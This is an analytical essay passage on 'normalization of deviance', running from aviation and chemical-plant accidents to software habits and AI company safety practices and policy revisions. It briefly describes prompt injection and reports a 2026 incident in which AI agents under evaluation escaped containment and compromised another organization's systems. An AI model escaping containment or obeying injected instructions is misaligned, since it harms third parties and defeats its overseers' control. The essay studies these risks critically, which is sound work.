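On 31 May 2014 a Gulfstream G-IV business jet ran off the end of a runway at Bedford, Massachusetts, and caught fire, killing all seven people on board. The pilots had not released the gust lock, which holds the control surfaces still on a parked aircraft. Before take-off they should have moved the elevators, ailerons and rudder as far as they would go in each direction, which would have revealed that the lock was still on. In *Runway Overrun During Rejected Takeoff* (2015), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported that the crew had not done the complete check before 98 per cent of their previous 175 take-offs in that aircraft.

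The NTSB thought the omissions were probably intentional, though it acknowledged having little hard evidence of the pilots' motives. It suggested that people who repeat a check for years without finding a fault come to see it as unimportant. These two pilots flew almost exclusively with each other, so their habits could change together with no outsider to notice. The NTSB called this "procedural drift", a term from the safety researcher Sidney Dekker. A later NTSB safety alert more bluntly called it "intentional, habitual noncompliance".

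This case is much closer to Banja's account than to Vaughan's. The rule was clear, and the company threatened to dismiss pilots who wilfully disregarded procedures. But the chief pilot, who was responsible for enforcing the rules, was one of the two men in the cockpit. The company had also passed a 2012 safety audit in which nobody watched the crew fly.

An unofficial workaround may have delayed the crew until it was too late to stop. Some G-IV pilots knew that if they forgot to release the lock before starting the engines, they could still free it by briefly cutting hydraulic pressure to the controls. Gulfstream had not approved this, but it worked on a parked or slowly taxiing aircraft. At Bedford, the crew could have stopped on the pavement if they had acted within about 11 seconds of the flying pilot first saying that the lock was on. One of them apparently tried the workaround at about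 150 knots, when the force of the air on the elevator prevented it from working. They began braking about ten seconds after the pilot's first remark and reduced power four seconds later.

The aircraft's design was also at fault. The gust lock was supposed to limit the throttles so that the jet couldn't gain any real speed, but on the G-IV they could move three to four times as far as Gulfstream intended. The US aviation regulator had accepted the design from drawings, without a physical test. The NTSB thought a lock that worked as intended would most likely have prevented the accident, even though the crew skipped the check.

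At the NTSB's request, the National Business Aviation Association (NBAA), an industry group, studied how common such omissions were. Its report, *Business Aviation Compliance With Manufacturer-Required Flight-Control Checks Before Takeoff* (2016), examined data from 143,756 flights by 379 aircraft between 2013 and 2015. Crews did only part of the check on 15.62 per cent of flights and none of it on 2.03 per cent. The true figures may well be higher, because the data came from operators that monitored their flights, and only about one per cent of business operators did so.

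The share of flights with no check averaged 2.80 per cent before the accident and 1.47 per cent after the NTSB's preliminary report, but was back to about two per cent by the end of 2015. The overall rate of incomplete or missing checks was 17.66 per cent up to the final accident report and 17.58 per cent in the three months after it. Publicity about seven deaths had little lasting effect, which suggests that remedies that rely on reminding people of the danger may not work well.

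The NBAA figures are much better evidence than Banja's anecdotes that professionals often skip a required step. But they do not show normalization happening, because the monthly rate moved between about 13 and 22 per cent without a steady rise. Some crews could still have been getting worse while others improved, since the figures are averages across hundreds of aircraft. The Bedford recordings do not show normalization happening either, because the crew was already skipping nearly every check.

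The NBAA mostly called for more discipline, though it also asked manufacturers to describe the check more clearly. The NTSB had raised the possibility that if crews follow procedures less often than designers and regulators assume, the designers and regulators may need to rely less heavily on those procedures.

### The furnace at Carbide Industries

Carbide Industries in Louisville, Kentucky, made calcium carbide by heating lime and coke in an electric furnace to more than 4,100°F. On 21 March 2011 the furnace exploded. Hot gas and debris broke through the window of the control room, 12 feet away, and fatally burned the two workers inside. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) could not determine the exact cause, but one possibility was that cooling water had leaked into the furnace through its worn cover.

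According to the CSB's *Electric Arc Furnace Explosion* (2013), smaller eruptions, which workers called "blows", had happened a few times a year for about 20 years before the 2011 explosion. Workers cleared away the ejected material and restarted the furnace. In 1991 a large eruption blew in the control room window, and the plant replaced it with reinforced glass. Another eruption damaged that glass in 2004, and the plant installed a double pane. The 2011 explosion blew in the double pane. When the CSB asked for any investigations of the earlier events and any engineering analysis behind the new windows, the company could produce none. Another blow had occurred earlier on the day of the explosion. An employee who heard booming from the furnace about 40 minutes before the explosion said that it "sounded normal".

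The CSB cited Vaughan's 1996 book and defined the concept as a gradual shift in what people regard as normal after repeated exposure to "deviant behavior", which in this case meant tolerating the blows. Rafael Moure-Eraso, who chaired the CSB, said in Occupational Health & Safety's *CSB Cites Risk Tolerance, 'Running Equipment to Failure' in Carbide Industries Blast* (2013) that "abnormal events become acceptable in everyday operations".

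Carbide fits Vaughan's concept more closely than Bedford does, because a fault in a machine came to seem normal. As with the O-rings, people survived each event and came to expect the next. The stronger windows probably helped make the fault seem normal, because they made the blows easier to live with. Sedlar and colleagues report a similar pattern elsewhere, in which staff treat a new safeguard as a solution to a known problem when it is only a backup. But there is no sign that Carbide had anything like the tests, calculations and formal reviews that made the O-ring damage look acceptable at NASA.

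It is also less clear than at NASA that everyone was following the rules. Federal rules on process safety did not apply to the furnace, because it held too little hazardous material, and the national furnace standard had no specific requirements for furnaces of this type. But Kentucky's labour authorities issued two citations after the explosion, one for a wilful violation, and the company was contesting both when the CSB reported. In the four or five months before the explosion, the company had also issued 26 work orders for leaks in the furnace cover but kept the furnace running. A new cover was on site but still needed its heat-resistant lining.

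The CSB recommended a safety standard for such furnaces and a programme of inspection and timely replacement at the plant. It also thought that a proper analysis of the earlier blows would probably have led the company to move the control room and watch the furnace by camera. Those changes would have protected the two workers even if everyone had still thought the blows were normal.

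## How do writers on software and AI use the idea?

Writers on software usually use the phrase as Banja did for hospitals, to mean that people skip a safety step so often that skipping it becomes normal. The programmer Dan Luu had never seen anyone apply the term to software when he wrote about habits at technology companies in *Normalization of deviance* (2015). Later writers on AI have gone back to Vaughan's own work, with mixed results.

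### Dan Luu on technology companies

Luu thinks the trouble starts when a new company sensibly puts nearly all its effort into growth, because it is worth almost nothing and has little to lose except its users' data. Years later it may be worth more than a billion dollars, and other businesses may stop work whenever its service goes down, but its staff still ignore risk as they did at the start. Engineers who join from more careful companies are shocked, try to fix things, and often leave when they can't.

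At NASA, the range of accepted damage grew. The companies Luu describes never had a standard to lower, and their practices can stay the same while the consequences of a failure become more serious.

Luu goes through Banja's paper to explain why people break existing rules, and matches its hospital stories with software ones. He covers six of Banja's seven factors, leaving out the disruption that the work itself and new technology can cause. That omission is odd because software tools change all the time.

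One of Luu's examples is flaky, a tool for automatic software tests that pass on one run and fail on the next. It runs such a test several times. Luu asked people from three companies what they thought the tool did, and they all guessed that it reported a failure if any run failed. In practice, companies use it to report a pass if any run passes.

Suppose a real bug makes a test fail in 30% of runs, and the runs are independent. With three tries, the tool reports a failure only if all three runs fail, which has a probability of 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. Under the rule that Luu's colleagues had imagined, the chance would be about 66%. The tool is attractive because it cuts false alarms just as sharply, so a test that fails 30% of the time for some harmless reason will almost never interrupt anyone. But a programmer who sees "pass" can't tell which kind of failure the tool has hidden. Real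 runs may not be independent, however. If the bug depends on something that stays the same between tries, such as the machine, the tool will catch it more than 2.7% of the time.

This is the closest of Luu's examples to Vaughan's concept, because people have come to accept an unexpected technical result without breaking a rule. But NASA's engineers examined their damaged O-rings, whereas a test failure can disappear before anyone looks at it.

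Luu also describes a well-meant violation. Careful companies release a change to a few machines first and to the rest in stages. An engineer who noticed that a database service was slow wrote a fix and sent it to every machine at once, to spare customers the delays. The fix exposed a bug and caused a global outage, the second worst Luu could think of. He compares this to Banja's phlebotomist, who tore her glove for the baby's sake. But he doesn't say how often engineers at the company had skipped the stages before, so the violation may not have been normalized.

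Luu's best description of gradual change comes from another programmer, Julia Evans. In it, a new employee is appalled at how a company does things. Longer-serving staff reply that they know and are concerned about it. The employee gets used to it and gives the same reply to the next newcomer. Luu adds that newcomers don't know whom to tell or how to get anything changed, and by the time they find out, they are no longer shocked. But the staff still say they are concerned, so they seem resigned to the problem, whereas NASA's engineers thought the risk acceptable.

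Luu's main remedy is to change what companies reward. Many promote people who launch new features or handle emergencies, and overlook those whose maintenance prevents emergencies. At one large company, someone senior ordered managers to reward maintenance better, then read survey data and spot-checked their decisions. Luu thinks maintenance was still not rewarded quite as well as other work, but people could do it without seriously damaging their careers. At another company, executives made pronouncements, sometimes with a video and a compulsory multiple-choice quiz, and the engineers mostly talked about how out of touch management was.

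Luu's evidence is all anecdotal, and he doesn't name most of the companies. He picked stories because they had shocked somebody, and he gives almost no figures. The stories make it plausible that software companies get used to bad practices, but not that most of them do.

### Bruce Schneier on computer security

In *IT Security and the Normalization of Deviance*, a January 2016 post, the security expert Bruce Schneier listed all seven of Banja's factors and said he saw them "again and again" in IT, especially in large organizations. He added that false alarms can wear down a team's diligence. But he described normalization as flagrant violations becoming normal even though everyone involved knows better, which is the opposite of what Vaughan found at NASA.

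A reader who signed as AlanS objected the same day. AlanS wrote that Vaughan had been criticizing the official story of misconduct, and that nobody can stop the process by confronting deviance when they see it, because "it is only 'deviance' in hindsight". This is slightly too strong, since NASA's engineers knew at the time that a scorched ring was not what they had predicted.

### Trusting AI because nothing has gone wrong yet

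In late 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an essay called *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, quoted its main argument. Rehberger says that companies treat the output of language models as reliable when they have good reason to know it isn't. A model may not follow its instructions, and an attacker can exploit this through prompt injection, by hiding instructions in material that the model reads. Companies nevertheless let models take actions with real consequences. Usually nothing bad happens, so they "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security", relax, and sometimes drop human checks altogether.

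Rehberger's use of the idea is closer to Vaughan's than Luu's or Schneier's is, because the companies he describes are departing from what engineers know about the technology, not necessarily from a written rule. But NASA's engineers had tests and calculations to rely on as well as past success. Past success is probably even weaker evidence in security than it was for the shuttle, because an attacker can wait until a system is worth attacking.

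In January 2026, Simon Willison predicted in *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends* that there would be a "Challenger disaster" within a year involving coding agents, which are AI programs that write and run code on a user's computer. Although he knew about the normalization of deviance, he admitted that he too gave agents almost unlimited access, and that each time his computer came to no harm he thought, "oh, it's fine".

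### Barkett and colleagues on AI companies

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) apply the idea at length to the companies that build the most advanced AI models. They argue that research on AI risk has focused on what the models might do and neglected the organizations that build them. They think a company could complete all its safety processes and still drift into disaster, without negligence or malice.

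They rely on three accidents. The first is Challenger, which they use to illustrate schedule pressure and false confidence from earlier safe flights.

At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a relief valve stuck open on 28 March 1979 and part of the reactor core melted. Barkett and colleagues say that operators had long handled small faults with unofficial workarounds and had drifted far from the written procedures. When the valve stuck, the instruments gave confusing and partly contradictory readings, and the operators misjudged the state of the reactor. They use the accident to illustrate structural secrecy. The example fits in part, because safety information existed but did not reach the people who could have acted on it. But the operators' immediate problem was their instruments, while Vaughan's term is about how organizations are structured. The workarounds also look more like the nurses'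 shared passwords than like NASA's formal approvals.

The third case is the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to faulty sensor data. Under competition from Airbus, Boeing had modified an old design instead of starting a new one, partly so that airlines could avoid costly simulator training. During development, Boeing gave MCAS more control over the aircraft and made it depend on a single sensor, and judged each change acceptable. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had left much of the safety analysis to Boeing employees. FAA managers overruled the agency's engineers when they raised concerns.

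Boeing's series of small approvals resembles NASA's. But Barkett and colleagues write that Boeing's engineers "knew the risks" and that the company's culture overrode them under commercial pressure. That account is closer to the amoral calculator model, which they reject. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) discuss the same three accidents in another paper on AI, *Unsafe at any AUC*. They classify Challenger and Three Mile Island as failures to perceive risk but Boeing as a failure of incentives, which seems the better classification.

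### The four mechanisms in AI companies

Barkett and colleagues draw four mechanisms from the accidents and earlier research, and say that all four now operate in AI companies.

Production pressure comes from competition among a few companies and between the United States and China. The paper says this competition makes safety work look like an obstacle and has reversed the burden of proof, as at NASA. The claim is plausible, but three of the four works it cites for the reversal date from 2014 to 2018, well before the present competition began, so those three can't show how any company now decides whether to release a model.

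False assurance from prior success arises when companies treat good test scores and uneventful releases as evidence of safety. Each model that causes no catastrophe then makes it harder to argue for stricter standards for the next. The paper also cites OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which AI agents under evaluation escaped containment and compromised another organization's live systems. That incident was a warning sign, not an uneventful success. Whether OpenAI normalized it depends on what the company decided afterward, which the paper does not cover.

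The evidence for structural secrecy is that safety teams, product teams and leaders have different information and incentives, and that several safety researchers have resigned and said publicly that their companies put products first. But leaders may have heard the researchers' objections and overruled them, in which case the problem was power rather than lost information.

The paper calls erosion of independent oversight perhaps the most advanced of the four. AI companies write their own safety policies, run their own tests and enforce the results themselves, much as Boeing certified its own work. But the paper also calls the governance of AI "embryonic", which means there has been little oversight to erode.

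These mechanisms only partly match Vaughan's three causes. Production pressure resembles the culture of production, though she emphasized demands that people took for granted more than pressure they felt. Structural secrecy is her own term, and she treated weak outside oversight as part of it. The production of culture, in which each formal acceptance became the precedent for the next, is mostly missing, and false assurance is a much simpler mistake. To show Vaughan's process at an AI company, a researcher would need records of successive decisions about the same anomaly, starting with what the engineers originally expected, but Barkett and colleagues had only public material.

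It is also less clear what an AI company would be deviating from. The paper acknowledges that AI has no mature standard, so whatever the industry does becomes the baseline.

### What the paper recommends

Barkett and colleagues want safety teams to report outside the management chain that is under pressure to release products, and to have the power to stop a release. They also want safety findings to go to people outside the company. Before each release, they want staff to imagine that it has ended in disaster and work out which decisions could have led to it.

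The paper calls for companies to demand new safety evidence for each generation of models and to investigate odd behaviour instead of classifying it as a known risk. Anyone who raises a safety objection should get a written answer, and the objection should go to someone outside the product's management. The paper also calls for outside evaluators who do not depend on the companies for money or access, and for an anonymous, no-fault system for reporting incidents, as in aviation. It recommends releasing models in stages, with evidence of safety required before each stage, and doing more research into how models work internally.

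This last proposal addresses the reversed burden of proof on the night before the Challenger launch. Some of the others are less convincing by the paper's own reasoning. The paper argues that new rules alone are unlikely to be enough, because normalization works through following rules. But written objections and pre-release exercises are also procedures that people can complete without changing their minds. Boisjoly put his objections in writing in July 1985, and the launch still went ahead the following January.

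Kroll and colleagues argue that dissent needs "real capacity to affect decisions", and that an organization has to agree beforehand which concerns will be decisive. Their example is the error budget, which engineers who keep large internet services running often use to limit how much failure a service may have. If the service exceeds the limit, the company delays new features. Leaders can usually override the limit, but doing so is deliberately made difficult and they have to account for it afterwards. The limit stays the same until someone openly changes it, so an exception doesn't automatically become the new standard. Kroll and colleagues point out that this works partly because companies lose money when their services fail. A company might have less reason to set itself such limits on harm to other people.

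### Telling normalization from learning

Barkett and colleagues admit that their evidence is consistent with normalization but does not prove it. Companies that are learning under difficult conditions could also have resignations and revise their safety policies, and the full record becomes available only after a disaster. The researchers also concede that AI companies are much more aware of their risks than NASA or Boeing were at a comparable stage. Several employ large safety teams and publicly discuss the dangers of their products. Barkett and colleagues reply that awareness isn't enough if the organization stays the same, but grant that this is easier to assert than to verify.

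The paper proposes a partial test based on the safety policies that AI companies publish and revise. A company is probably learning if its revisions follow new safety information, and probably normalizing deviance if they follow competitors' moves. According to the paper, normalization should also make policies more permissive, while learning should make their thresholds more precise or stricter.

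The timing half of this test has a serious problem, because NASA might have passed it. NASA and Thiokol widened what they would accept after inspecting damaged rings and running new tests, which gave them new safety information. Also, if competitors release models every few weeks, almost any revision will follow a competitor's move. The direction of NASA's change would have raised more suspicion, but a company can also loosen a rule because it turned out to be unnecessary.

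*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) provides some evidence on the direction in which AI developers' safety policies are changing. It compared successive versions of seven developers' policies and found 306 significant changes to existing commitments. About 75% weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. For example, Google DeepMind had set a threshold for AI that substantially speeds up research, such as by doubling the 2020–2024 rate, but the next version mentioned only "historical rates". The developers also added 173 new commitments. Anthropic's Claude models helped code the changes and did all the reliability checks, even though the sample included Anthropic's policies. No person other than Zhu coded the changes independently.

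Zhu did not record what prompted each revision, so the study can't settle the question of timing. But some policies now mention competitors. OpenAI's April 2025 policy lets the company adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protection. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*, conclude that the framework allows OpenAI's chief executive to release more dangerous capabilities, especially if other developers do so. DeepMind added a provision that lets it consider how much risk a model adds to what competitors' models already pose. These clauses make competitive pressure a formal part of safety decisions, as the paper's account of normalization would predict. But each company adopted its clause openly and in advance, which looks more like a deliberate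 choice than a gradual failure to notice risk.

Zhu also checked whether the developers' announcements and change logs clearly identified each change. These documents did not clearly identify 70% of the weakened commitments, compared with 52% of the strengthened ones. Zhu thinks structural secrecy could explain why change logs omit details, but not why they omit unfavourable changes more often. A better explanation may be that organizations advertise the commitments they add and say less about those they loosen. However, the gap nearly disappears if mentioning the general type of change counts as disclosure.
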